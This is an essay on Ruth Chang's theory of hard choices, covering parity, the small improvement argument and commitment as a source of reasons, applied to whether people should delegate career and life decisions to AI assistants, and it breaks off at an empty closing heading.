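# Ruth Chang on hard choices, character and delegating decisions to AI

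## What is the worry about letting AI make our choices?

Ruth Chang is a philosopher who holds the Chair of Jurisprudence at the University of Oxford. For some thirty years she has studied what she calls hard choices, in which each option is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and yet the two are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". She holds that people can settle these choices by committing to an option, and that doing so helps make them who they are. People now bring such choices to AI assistants, and if choosing helps make them who they are, it matters when they ask the AI to choose for them.

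Chang came to the subject through law. She has a law degree from Harvard and a doctorate from Oxford, and she taught philosophy at Rutgers University before taking a chair whose earlier holders include H.L.A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin, according to *Ruth Chang*, a profile in the student newspaper Cherwell. Her TED talk on hard choices has about 10 million views, according to the website Then Do Better.

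### A graduate between law and philosophy

The talk, which DailyGood has transcribed, centers on a choice Chang faced when she left college. She could not decide between philosophy and law, so she listed the reasons for and against each on a yellow pad. She loved philosophy, but she came from a modest immigrant family, and a life spent thinking in armchairs seemed extravagant to her. The list did not settle the matter, and she wished that God or Netflix would send her a DVD of her two possible careers so that she could see which was better. Afraid of ending up an unemployed philosopher, she took the safe option and became a lawyer. She found that lawyering "wasn't who I was" and later moved to philosophy.

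Chang describes her choice between law and philosophy again in an interview with the German newspaper Tagesspiegel, titled *how to think rationally* in English. Law offered financial security and was what her family was pressing for, but it bored her. Philosophy was difficult and male-dominated, and it might leave her homeless, "but I loved it and could commit to it".

Suppose a graduate in the same position today types her whole yellow pad into an AI assistant and asks which career to take. The assistant can give her something closer to the DVD than Chang ever had: typical earnings, first-hand accounts of both working lives, and perhaps a forecast based on how people like her have fared. But Chang says the choice can still be hard even with full information about both careers, because the difficulty comes from how the options compare, not from how little the chooser knows. Villiger (2026)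 reaches a similar verdict in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, even assuming an unbiased AI that draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist. He argues that if the values of the options do not already determine the rational choice, the AI's help does not change that.

### Information, advice and substitution

How worrying this is depends largely on how the graduate uses the assistant. She may use it as a source of information. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on the design of decision-making machines, Chang imagines a career app that reports what share of people with a psychological and cognitive profile like the user's have succeeded as lawyers, and what share as graphic designers. The user adds the figures to her other pros and cons and then decides "in the old-fashioned, human way". An assistant can also prompt her to reflect and reach her own insight. Villiger points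 out that someone torn between two options may realize what she wants while talking to a chatbot, much as she might with a friend.

She may also use the assistant as an adviser that recommends law. The assistant then does some of the weighing as well as the research, but she can still disagree. Or she may use it as a substitute and treat its answer as the decision. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, could even accept the place at law school and turn down the other offer for her.

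Chang distinguishes only between AI as a "mere aid" and AI as a substitute. An AI adviser deserves separate treatment because it can be either, depending on whether the person reading its advice treats it as one consideration among many or as the final decision. Chang makes this point about employers, judges and loan officers, who can treat a machine's output as settling the matter, ignore it, or do something in between. A graduate who enrols in law without further thought because the AI recommended it has used a substitute, whatever the maker calls the product.

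Despite these worries, Chang thinks we should welcome help from machines. She expects technology to assist people with decisions about schools, careers, marriage and children, and governments with decisions about taxes, healthcare and war. She sees a problem even with using machines only as aids, because they learn from data supplied by flawed people and so reproduce those people's prejudices. Partly for that reason, some technologists want a strict ban on machines that decide in our place. Chang thinks this is misguided, because she doubts that any government or organisation could enforce a ban, certainly not worldwide, and because such machines are already in use. Social media algorithms decide what news people read, and banking algorithms have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage. She would instead put the effort into making such machines useful and safe, which for her includes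 designing them to recognise hard choices.

Her two reasons are good ones against relying on a ban, but they do little to settle whether the graduate would do well to let a machine choose her career. Chang's mortgage example also differs from the graduate's case. A mortgage algorithm replaces a loan officer, and the applicant never had that decision to make. The graduate, however, would give up a choice of her own if she let a machine decide between law and philosophy.

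The worry applies only to some of the questions a person might ask. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* draws on Chang to separate a question such as "What is the best career path for me?" from the question of which stock will bring the best return. Even if a person has a lot of their own money at stake, there will be a fact about which stock paid more, and a better forecaster has a better chance of finding it. Chang disputes that there is a comparable fact about which of two careers is better.

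### How many people ask

The graduate's question is no longer unusual. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey for Elon University of 1,505 US adults, 1,163 of whom used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of these users, 43% turned to the models for major decisions. About a third said a model had played a role in a career change, and 17% said the same about choosing a new place to live.

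Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their personal lives. That figure excludes requests for objective information. About 26% of the guidance conversations were about work and careers, which is nearly 10,000 conversations, or about 1.5% of the filtered sample.

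It is much less clear how many of these people let the AI make the decision. "Played a role" could cover anything from looking up a salary to doing what the AI said, and Anthropic cannot tell from its transcripts what anyone did next. People seem rarely to hand over their judgement entirely. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgements or value-laden decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though the rates were substantially higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Some users had Claude script a whole courtship, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and appeared to send the messages as written.

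People can also take an AI's advice without handing over the choice, and the evidence on how far they follow it is mixed. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those assigned to discuss their health, career or relationships reported that they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that people say yes to this question rather easily. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a charitable donation decision, with real money at stake, after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human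 advisers, but their donations did not differ across the three conditions. Evidently, people can think highly of an adviser without letting it decide for them. However, donating in an experiment is very different from choosing a career, and we can't tell from either study how the graduate would behave.

### Reasons, values, character and moral skill

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. The salary is a reason to go into law, and the boredom is a reason not to. Everything on Chang's yellow pad was a reason of this kind, and each would hold whatever she decided. Chang thinks people can also create reasons by committing to an option.

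The word "value" has two uses that are easily confused. The value of an option is what is good about it, such as the security of a legal career, the excitement of philosophical work, or the time that either leaves for a family. A person's values are what she cares about and tries to live by. Sharma and colleagues use the word in this personal sense, for "deeper guiding principles" that hold across situations, rather than shallow preferences that come and go. Chang's account of hard choices starts from the value of options. The difference matters because an assistant can misjudge how good a legal career is, or it can describe both careers accurately and still steer the graduate away from what she cares about.

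Character is the fairly settled pattern in what a person cares about, notices and tends to do. A graduate who gives up a safe income for work she loves shows something of her character. Chang thinks she may also be forming it, and that small choices can form character too if the chooser cares about them.

Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it and act on it. "Moral" is meant broadly here. The graduate uses this skill to work out what she owes to parents who made sacrifices for her, and also to tell a career she wants from one that merely impresses her friends. Many skills can lapse without much harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of steering by the stars, which hardly anyone needs now that there is GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only when a person needs it to see her situation accurately, to sense what matters to her, or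 to act accordingly, and moral skill plainly meets that condition.

### Three arguments

People may be uneasy about the graduate's request for quite different reasons. One objection, which can be called the authorship argument, is about whose choice it is. A commitment must be the chooser's own, because committing to an option means putting oneself behind it. An assistant can recommend philosophy to the graduate, or even enrol her in it, but it cannot commit to philosophy for her.

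In her TED talk, Chang says that people who commit themselves in hard choices take authorship of their own lives. Cherwell reports her view that no machine, however sophisticated, can exercise this power for us. She compares letting AI choose for us to following the plans of well-meaning parents, who want their child to become a doctor, marry a certain girl and move to a certain city. There may be nothing wrong with any of these plans, but a child who follows them all becomes the version of himself that his parents wanted.

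According to the practice argument, people learn to judge what matters by making their own choices, and this ability fades if they stop using it. A graduate who hands enough of her choices to an AI assistant will become worse at judging them, including those that no assistant can make for her.

The main sources for this worry are writers other than Chang, above all the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who is associated with the term "moral deskilling". Chang comes close to the idea when she tells Tagesspiegel that caring is something we "have to" practise. But the claim that using AI wears caring away is a further claim about cause and effect, and it needs evidence of a kind that Chang does not offer in that interview.

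According to the distortion argument, an assistant that must rank law and philosophy will mislead the graduate if the two are on a par. Neither would then be the better career for her, so the ranking would misstate their value, and she would act on it.

Chang makes this argument too, usually with hiring as her example. She says that an algorithm that ranks one candidate above another when the two are on a par has "forced a falsehood into reality". She blames an assumption that engineers took from economics and psychology, that one option must always be better than another, worse, or equally good.

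The graduate's case shows how the three arguments differ. If an assistant correctly tells her that the two careers are on a par, then picks philosophy for her anyway, it has distorted nothing, but the authorship argument still applies. If she wants only advice and the assistant wrongly reports that law is better, the decision remains hers, but she makes it on a false basis. The practice argument gives her little reason to worry if she consults the assistant once in her life. If she consults it every day, the argument applies even to easy choices, where one option is better and a ranking would be true.

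These arguments also depend to different degrees on Chang's claim that options can be on a par. Someone who thinks that one of two careers must be better, or that the two must be equally good, can still accept the practice argument. But that person has to reject the distortion argument, and would need a different basis for the authorship argument than the one Chang gives.

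## What makes a choice hard?

Chang argues mostly by elimination that some options are on a par. She takes a familiar kind of choice, argues that the usual explanations of why it is hard all fail, and offers parity as the remaining explanation.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, describes a hard choice as one in which one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other relevant respects, and neither seems to be at least as good as the other overall. The graduate's choice between law and philosophy fits this description. The word "seems" keeps the description neutral, so someone who believes that one career must really be better can still agree that the choice looks like this. Chang leaves out some choices that people call hard, such as cutting off your arm to save your life, which is hard to do even though it is easy to see that you should.

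"Overall" needs explaining, because Chang thinks one thing can be better than another only in some respect. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, she points out that "You are better than me" is not a complete thought until we know whether the speaker means better morally, at spelling, or at balancing work and life. She calls the respect that matters in a comparison its covering consideration. For desserts it might be tastiness, and for the graduate it is something like goodness as a career for her. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) adds that a covering consideration may be just a list of the things that matter, such as salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for a family. Naming the covering consideration guards against switching to a different one partway through an argument, for instance by showing that law is better paid and concluding that it is the better career.

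### Is the chooser missing information?

Chang challenges most people's first thought, that a choice is hard because we do not know enough. She gives a case in which the chooser seems to know everything relevant.

Suppose you can have lemon sorbet or apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both. The sorbet is tart and cold, the pie is sweet and warm, and you judge that neither tastes better. To test whether they taste equally good, you add a dollop of whipped cream to the pie, which makes it taste better than before. But the pie with cream still does not taste better to you than the sorbet.

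Chang calls the reasoning that follows the small improvement argument. She traces the first version of it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Applied to the desserts, it runs like this:

1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream tastes better than the pie.
3. The pie with cream does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. So the pie and the sorbet do not taste equally good.
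5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet in taste, nor worse, nor equally good.

You make the judgements in lines 1 to 3 by tasting. To reach line 4, Chang assumes that if two things taste equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison of taste. So if the pie and the sorbet tasted equally good, the pie with cream would taste better than the sorbet, because it tastes better than the plain pie. But you found that it does not. Line 5 combines lines 1 and 4. Chang suggests using two dollops of cream and some cinnamon if you worry that the cream made too little difference to notice.

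The example is about taste because you have what Chang calls first-personal authority over how things taste to you. Within a margin of error, your judgement settles the matter. A sceptic would have to say that one of the desserts does taste better to you, although you have tried both and deny it. This authority has limits. When Chang used coffee and tea as her example, the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that our memory of the first drink is already fading by the time we taste the second, which he said had happened to him with whiskies. Chang responded by replacing the drinks with two dresses that you can see side by side, and asking which you like better.

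Few important choices are like the choice between desserts. *Hard Choices* gives one exception, a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, where what matters is which you find more painful. But people don't have the same authority over which career is better for them, so a sceptic can accept the whole argument about desserts and still insist that the graduate just doesn't know which career is better.

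For such cases Chang requires only practical certainty, rather than knowledge, that neither option is better. Being practically certain means being confident enough given what is at stake. You can be practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights and carry on to work, but you would want more confidence that you hadn't left a baby in the car. Chang imagines a hiring committee that studies everything two philosophers have written, collects opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the committee members have positive evidence that neither candidate is better, so they are not uncertain. Anyone who says that one candidate must be better, or that the two must be exactly equal, has to explain why careful people so often go wrong in this way.

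This is weaker than the case of the desserts. Committee members who find the arguments evenly matched will report that neither candidate is better, but they would report the same if one were better by a margin too small or too complicated for them to detect. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) calls her grounds for doubting the ignorance view "by no means conclusive" and asks unpersuaded readers to grant the point for the sake of argument.

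Chang also has a version of the small improvement argument that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. If the legal career pays enough, it will be better than the philosophical one, and if it pays little enough, it will be worse. Chang finds it very plausible that between careers this different, a single dollar cannot turn the worse one into the better one. If so, there must be some salary in between at which law is neither better nor worse. The careers cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. The argument will remind many readers of the ancient puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one. A sceptic will say that one particular dollar does make the difference,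 but that we cannot tell which.

### Can we compare the options at all?

If the small improvement argument works, none of the three usual relations holds between the pie and the sorbet. Philosophers who accept this, such as Joseph Raz, have most often concluded that the two are incomparable, and Chang has to show that this doesn't follow.

Chang calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures them. For example, we have no unit for measuring the intellectual satisfaction of philosophy as 1.18 times the financial security of law. But the lack of a common unit cannot be what makes the choice hard, since many easy choices lack one too. We know that a lifetime's achievement contributes more to your well-being than a slice of apple pie does, even though we have no units for either.

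Incomparable options stand in no positive relation to each other. Chang explains that calling one thing better than another states how the two relate, while calling it "not better" states only how they do not relate, much as "not red" leaves open what colour something is. If law and philosophy are incomparable as careers for the graduate, only negative statements about how they compare are true.

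*Hard Choices* argues against the view that the options in a hard choice are incomparable, starting from the assumption that people can make hard choices rationally. When options are equally good, it makes sense to pick one at random, because we have compared them and found that neither is better. When they are incomparable, Chang says, we have reached no conclusion and can only "plump" for one. Her example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either join the Free French or stay at home with his mother, and who in Sartre's view has no reasons either way. Choosing a career does not seem to be like that. People deliberate about it and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options, which is difficult to understand if the options cannot be compared.

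Raz denies that a rational choice needs a comparison. He holds that a choice is justified so long as the option you take is not worse than any alternative. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable and you want the pear. In Raz's view, wanting something is not a reason to have it, so the want did not count when you weighed the fruits, but it can still make choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that if the want mattered to the choice from the start, Raz counts it twice. Otherwise, bringing it in changes the question, and the pear is better by the new standard.

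I don't think this dilemma is decisive, because Raz could say that wants help determine a choice only when reasons fail to settle it, which is different from counting wants twice.

 Someone who says "neither was worse, and I felt like the pear" seems to have explained her choice well enough.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. Her chaining argument for this does not depend on any view about rational choice. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect of creativity, then another slightly worse than him, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.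 Chang's principle is that when two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before. If this principle is right, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the one above him, and eventually with Michelangelo.

Chang admits that the principle has exceptions. Suppose we cannot balance one person's well-being against another's, so that one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If Ann's well-being is 10 and Bob's is 9 in one state, and Ann's is 9 and Bob's is 10 in a second, the two states are incomparable. But if Ann's well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first. Small changes can also add up to a new relevant respect. A lawyer whose salary climbs step by step from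 $82,000 to $515,600 at some point joins the upper class, which may matter in its own right. Chang therefore restricts the argument to cases where we can trade the relevant respects off against each other and no new ones appear. She says one such case is enough for her purposes.

Her critics object more generally that the argument has the same form as the puzzle about the heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that "comparable" could be vague only if "better", "worse", "equally good" or "on a par" were vague too. If so, the chaining argument is only as secure as her case against vagueness in general.

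### A fourth relation

Parity, or being on a par, would be a fourth way for options to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Chang calls the assumption that there are only three ways "trichotomy", and she thinks we get it from measurement. Given any two lengths, either one is greater or they are equal. The same is true of any two numbers, so a computer system that gives every option a single score cannot represent two options as being on a par.

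To show that trichotomy is not true by definition, Chang imagines a community of "dichotomists", who recognise only better and worse. A visitor tells one of them that his talk and hers were equally interesting, and he cannot tell whether this is praise or an insult. We would say that he has overlooked equality, and Chang thinks that the rest of us may have overlooked a further way two things can compare.

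*Hard Choices* defines parity by two features of the difference in value between options. The difference may have a bias, meaning it favours one option, and it has a magnitude, which may be zero.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its magnitude more than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
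| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

Lemon sorbet is much tastier than a saucer of mud, and the difference in tastiness between the sorbet and itself is zero. Chang says that the sorbet and the pie differ in a way that favours neither, and that this difference is greater than zero even though we have no unit to measure it in.

Chang explains that this is possible because values have qualities as well as quantities. Options are on a par if they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood overall. A proper bowl of sorbet is in the same neighbourhood as a generous slice of pie, but a thimbleful of sorbet is not, and the pie is better. Similarly, a student essay that is original but undeveloped and one that is solid but derivative may both deserve a B without either being better. She accepts that these conditions are imprecise. They make parity easier to picture, but whether anything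 belongs in the last row of the table still depends on the arguments about the pie and Mozart.

Unlike equality, parity is also not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. The graduate therefore cannot count on one more point in favour of law to settle her choice. Even if law and philosophy were on a par in every respect except salary, and law paid more, Chang says it would not follow that law was the better career.

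### Could the comparison be vague?

Vagueness is the main rival explanation. Its leading defender, the philosopher John Broome, argues in *Incommensurateness is vagueness* that when neither of two things seems better and they do not seem equally good, this is because "better" is vague. Chang says that most people who write on the subject favour some kind of indeterminacy, but Elson, who defends the vagueness view in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, says that it has not proven popular.

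A vague word has borderline cases. With some men, for example, there seems to be no fact about whether they are bald. Suppose there are several acceptable ways of making "tastes better" precise, some of which give more weight to refreshment and others to comfort. The sorbet beats both pies on some of them, loses to both on others, and falls between the two on a few. The pie with cream beats the plain pie on all of them. Then the cream improves the pie, but there is no fact about whether either pie beats the sorbet. You report that neither the pie nor the sorbet is better, when you are entitled to say only that neither is clearly better. If so, the small improvement argument starts from judgements that are not quite true, and it gives us no reason to believe in a fourth relation. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a similar objection to those who use the argument to establish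 incomparability.

Broome's view also applies beyond value. He points out that sometimes neither of two colours seems redder, yet they do not seem equally red. One might be a red with a little orange in it and the other a red with a little purple. Few people would want to add a fourth relation to the theory of colour to explain this, and if vagueness explains the colours, it may explain the careers as well. Chang could answer that shades differ in quality just as values do, but parity would then distinguish value from the rest of the world less than she thinks. However, Broome calls neither of his two arguments for the general view conclusive, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a formal model that allows for both vagueness and incommensurability.

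Chang's main reply is that we can always settle a vague case arbitrarily, but not a hard one. In *The Possibility of Parity* she imagines Jack and Jill sorting things into piles. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness. Jack flips a coin and puts him in the "bald" pile. Jill puts him in the other, but they have nothing to argue about. Next they have to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. If Jack says yes and Jill says no, they really disagree, and flipping a coin would not settle the question. Chang calls the question that stays open after an arbitrary decision a "resolutional remainder".

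Chang uses a case with little at stake to argue that the difference does not lie in how little anyone cares whether Herbert is bald. A teacher who arbitrarily declares that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled which is more beautiful. That seems right, but it would seem just as right if one painting really were more beautiful and the teacher did not know which, since an arbitrary declaration cannot settle a question that already has an answer. Chang reports a related objection from Wasserman, and replies that the question can stay open without the answer being "better", "worse" or "equally good". She can fairly say this, but then her argument against vagueness relies on her argument against ignorance, which is strong for desserts and inconclusive for careers.

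A defender of vagueness can also say that some words are both vague and worth arguing about. Chang objects that this would be a new kind of vagueness, which its proponents must explain. That may be right, but parity is a new idea too, and it isn't obvious which of the two should get the benefit of the doubt. Parity also doesn't rule out every choice made without commitment. *Hard Choices* says that it would be irrational to flip a coin between two careers, but allows that a person may rationally drift into one because it is the easiest path.

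Chang also argues against the vagueness view from choices made in sequence. Suppose a woman chooses interior design over banking. She can then swap design for the same banking career without its year-end bonus. Both choices are hard, and if she may go either way in each, she can end up with a career that is worse than one she could have had. The vagueness view rules this out, because no single way of making "better" precise puts design above banking and also puts banking without the bonus above design. Broome accepts this and says that such a person "necessarily does something wrong". Chang thinks she does nothing wrong, because hard choices are where people may change direction, even if they end up worse off than they could have been.

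The strength of this argument depends on how much time passes between the two choices. If ten years pass, few people would call the woman irrational, but she may have changed in those years, and defenders of vagueness can give that explanation too. If she makes both choices in one afternoon, with all the offers in front of her, she has given up a bonus for nothing, which looks like a mistake. Chang has given defenders of vagueness something to explain, but she has not refuted them.

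### Do people make these judgements?

The small improvement argument starts from three judgements, and philosophers had mostly relied on their own. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) asked 99 paid online participants to imagine choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and to say whether law was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. The participants then compared law plus two additional holidays with art, and finally law with and without the holidays.

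Of the 99 people, 42 said that law was neither better nor worse than art. After the holidays were added to the legal career, 33 of the 42 still said so, and 20 of those 33 also said that the holidays made law better. About a fifth of the sample made all three judgements. Another 97 people compared jobs at two similar law firms. About 85% of those who began with "neither" switched to the firm that offered the holidays, as one would expect if they had thought the jobs equally good. Only one person made all three judgements. In a second experiment, the options were a weekly outing with friends and weekly sport, and the improvement was one dollar. Of those who began with "neither", 60% still said so after the dollar was added, and about 71% of these agreed that the dollar was an improvement.

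Chang cites this work as a sign that people make the judgements she needs, and some participants did. Most did not, but this does not count against her, since many simply preferred one of the careers and she never claims that everyone finds the same choices hard. The more serious problem is that participants could not answer that the options were equally good, that they did not know, or that there was no fact of the matter. Someone who was unsure, or who found the comparison vague, would probably have chosen "neither better nor worse". The results therefore fit vagueness and ignorance about as well as they fit parity.

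Messerli and Reuter tried to test for incomparability. They asked 71 people who had judged law neither better nor worse than architecture how many extra holidays would settle the choice, and how important holidays were to them. They reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would choose based on the holidays alone, so those who cared most about holidays would need the fewest. They found no significant correlation (r = −0.07), and took this to favour parity or something like it. The evidence is thin, because a study of 71 people could easily miss a modest correlation, and Raz need not agree that incomparability would produce one.

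### If hard choices are not cases of parity

If Chang were wrong about parity, the practice argument about the graduate and her AI assistant would not be affected. The effect on the other two arguments would depend on which rival view is right.

Incomparability would do the least harm to Chang's argument. If law and philosophy cannot be compared as careers for the graduate, an assistant that ranks law first still misstates their value, so the distortion argument still fully holds. Chang's account of commitment would need a new foundation. But there would be no better career for the assistant to discover, and on Raz's view the graduate's own wants may justify the choice.

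If the comparison is vague, a single ranking overstates how clearly one option beats the other. Law comes first on some acceptable ways of weighing security against excitement and second on others, so an assistant that gives only one order relies on one weighting and hides the others. Its designers could mostly fix this by having it show the alternatives. Vagueness would be a bigger problem for the authorship argument. If an arbitrary decision is always permissible, the graduate could let a coin or an assistant decide. She may still want to choose for herself, so that her career reflects what she cares about, but that reason would not come from how the options compare.

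The authorship argument would be weakened most if choices were hard because of ignorance. One career would then be better for the graduate, or the two would be equally good, and a ranking of them could be correct. An assistant with better evidence than hers might be worth following, as a good forecaster is on stocks. Its likely fault would be overconfidence, which it could avoid by giving a probability. Some who hold this view allow that the answer may be impossible to find out. The assistant would then be guessing too, though its guess could still be correct. The authorship argument could still rest on people's right to run their own lives even when others know better.

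Chang's best argument against the view that ignorance makes choices hard is about desserts. Nobody needs an AI to choose a dessert, because the diner's own judgement settles the matter. Her case is weakest for the choices people do ask AI about, such as careers, relationships and places to live, because their own judgement doesn't settle which option is better.

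## How can committing to an option create a reason?

Suppose law and philosophy are on a par for the graduate, so neither career comes out ahead on her yellow pad. She still has to choose. In *Hard Choices*, Chang assigns a different response to each way two options can compare. When they are on a par, she thinks the chooser can add a reason that was not on the pad.

### Picking, plumping, committing and drifting

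When one option is better, a rational person chooses it. When the options are equally good, such as identical cans of soup, she "picks" one arbitrarily. When they are incomparable, she can only "plump" for one, which is also arbitrary. Chang counts picking as rational because it follows a comparison, but places plumping outside rational choice.

When options are on a par, a person can commit or drift. To commit to an option is to put yourself behind some feature of it. The graduate might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, or to the financial security of law. To drift into an option is to choose it intentionally without putting yourself behind any feature of it. The graduate might drift into a career because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents. Chang remarks that law schools are full of drifters, and she seems to have been one herself, since she went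 into law because it was safe. Drifting is not irrational, since nothing on the pad counts against either career overall. But only committing can give the graduate more reason to take one career than the other.

Drifting and committing can be hard to tell apart. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) allows that people can commit without deciding to, and even without noticing. Two graduates may both enter law because it is safe, but one drifted there while the other committed to security. Chang suggests that one way to tell whether a commitment persists is to ask how things strike the person. If security still strikes a graduate as a reason to stay in law, she is committed to it. If it only explains how she ended up there, she probably drifted.

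### Given reasons and will-based reasons

In *Grounding practical normativity*, Chang (2013) sorts the traditional accounts of what makes a fact a reason into three families. On the first, the pain of touching a hot poker is a reason to avoid it because pain is bad, or because it is a basic truth that pain is such a reason. On the second, the pain is a reason because you want to avoid it. The third traces reasons to an act of will. Its oldest version appeals to God's commands, and later versions replace God's will with our own.

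Chang thinks the first two views both treat reasons as given to us. We can't decide what is valuable or what to want. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, Chang (2021) adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone offered you a million dollars to want a saucer of mud for its own sake, you still wouldn't want it, however hard you tried.

Chang's own view, hybrid voluntarism, is that some reasons are given and others are will-based, meaning they are reasons because someone has willed them to be. The same fact can be both kinds of reason. The excitement of philosophy is already a given reason for the graduate to study it, and if she commits to that excitement, it becomes a will-based reason as well.

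Given reasons take priority over will-based ones. A person can create a will-based reason only when her given reasons have "run out", meaning that they don't fully determine what she should do. This happens when options are on a par, or when one option is better but by no definite amount. Even then, the reason she creates can never overturn what her given reasons have already settled.

Chang illustrates both rules with a holiday bonus that you could give to Oxfam or spend on a new laptop. Suppose the given reasons favour Oxfam, though by no exact amount. You can commit to the laptop's extra speed, which gives you more reason to buy it than you had before, but you should still give the money to Oxfam. If the two options are instead on a par, your commitment to the extra speed may give you most reason, all things considered, to buy the laptop.

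In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) gives a simpler condition: we can create reasons whenever no scale of units measures the reasons at stake. If all that matters is the number of lives saved, then saving five is exactly five times as good as saving one, and committing to an option cannot add a reason for it. If what matters is moral goodness, no such scale exists, so committing can add a reason even though saving five is better. Since few choices come with exact units, she concludes that we can commit "pretty much all the time". This includes many choices that are not hard, although under the rules she set out in 2013, committing can change what you have most reason to do only where the given reasons favour neither option.

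### Committing to Harry

Chang explains what a commitment does using the example of Harry, who wants to see a Broadway show but is $50 short of the ticket price. You don't have a reason to pay for every stranger's theatre ticket. If Harry is the barista you chat with each morning, you have reasons to do things like tip him well and ask after his pet iguana, but probably no reason to buy his ticket, and certainly none to give him a kidney. If you have committed to him, you may have reasons to buy the ticket and to give him the kidney.

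She then imagines that you and Harry are together but uncommitted when gall bladder disease puts him in hospital. He is barely aware of his surroundings, his bedpan is full, and no nurse is in sight. You see the bedpan as the nurses' problem. If you had committed to Harry, the same full bedpan might strike you as a reason, perhaps an urgent one, to empty it yourself. Chang argues that by committing to Harry you will his interests to be reasons for you, and that your willing makes them so.

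Given reasons take priority here too. If you are an oncologist close to developing a cancer vaccine, and the anaesthetic for a kidney donation would dull the creativity you need to finish it, you have most reason to keep your kidney. Committing to Harry gives you more reason to donate, but it cannot outweigh your reasons not to.

A commitment also changes later reasons indirectly. Once you have committed to Harry, you will probably act in ways that lead him to rely on you, and his reliance gives you given reasons that you didn't have before. Refusing him a kidney might have been permissible when you were first dating but could now be wrong. These reasons outlast the commitment. You can withdraw your will from Harry's interests as freely as you put it there, but you still owe him something for the expectations you raised. Chang gives alimony as an example. If you commit to Brad Pitt while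 alone in your living room, you can drop him with almost no consequences, because he never relied on you. The graduate's case is more like Harry's. If she commits to philosophy and enrols, teachers and fellow students may come to count on her, and after a few years she could have strong reasons to stay that she did not have on the day she chose.

### Why a commitment is not a promise, a desire or a plan

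Committing to an option differs from making a promise, which needs someone else to receive it. Chang describes a carefree bachelor in a Hollywood romance who must "commit" before the heroine boards her plane. He could sincerely promise to cherish her, just as he might promise to collect her dry cleaning, but she would still be waiting for him to resolve, by himself, that she is the one.

A commitment isn't a strong desire either, because you can decide to commit to Harry but can't decide to want his life to go well. People also keep commitments they have no desire to keep, like the middle-aged man who does his morning exercises but hates them. If a commitment were instead an endorsement of your own desires, it would be directed at yourself rather than at Harry. Chang calls a person a narcissist if she supports Harry because she endorses *her* concerns about him.

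Committing to Harry also takes more than believing that your relationship with him has special value. Chang imagines your exact double, who has the same evidence about her own identical Harry. You can rationally commit while she rationally declines, which would be strange if committing were only believing what the evidence supports.

Plans come closer, because you can decide to make one and then keep it for years. But planning to cut off your thumb at noon gives you no reason to do it. You would be inconsistent if you kept the plan and did nothing, but Chang thinks that avoiding inconsistency is different from having a reason to act.

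Since none of these states amounts to a commitment, she concludes that committing is a distinct activity of the will. Like her argument for parity, this is an argument by elimination. She quickly dismisses the possibility that a mixture of beliefs, desires and plans could amount to a commitment, because each of them fails on its own. But a mixture can have features that none of its parts has. A plan to look after Harry, together with a settled concern for him, might explain most of what she describes.

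### Is the will really the source?

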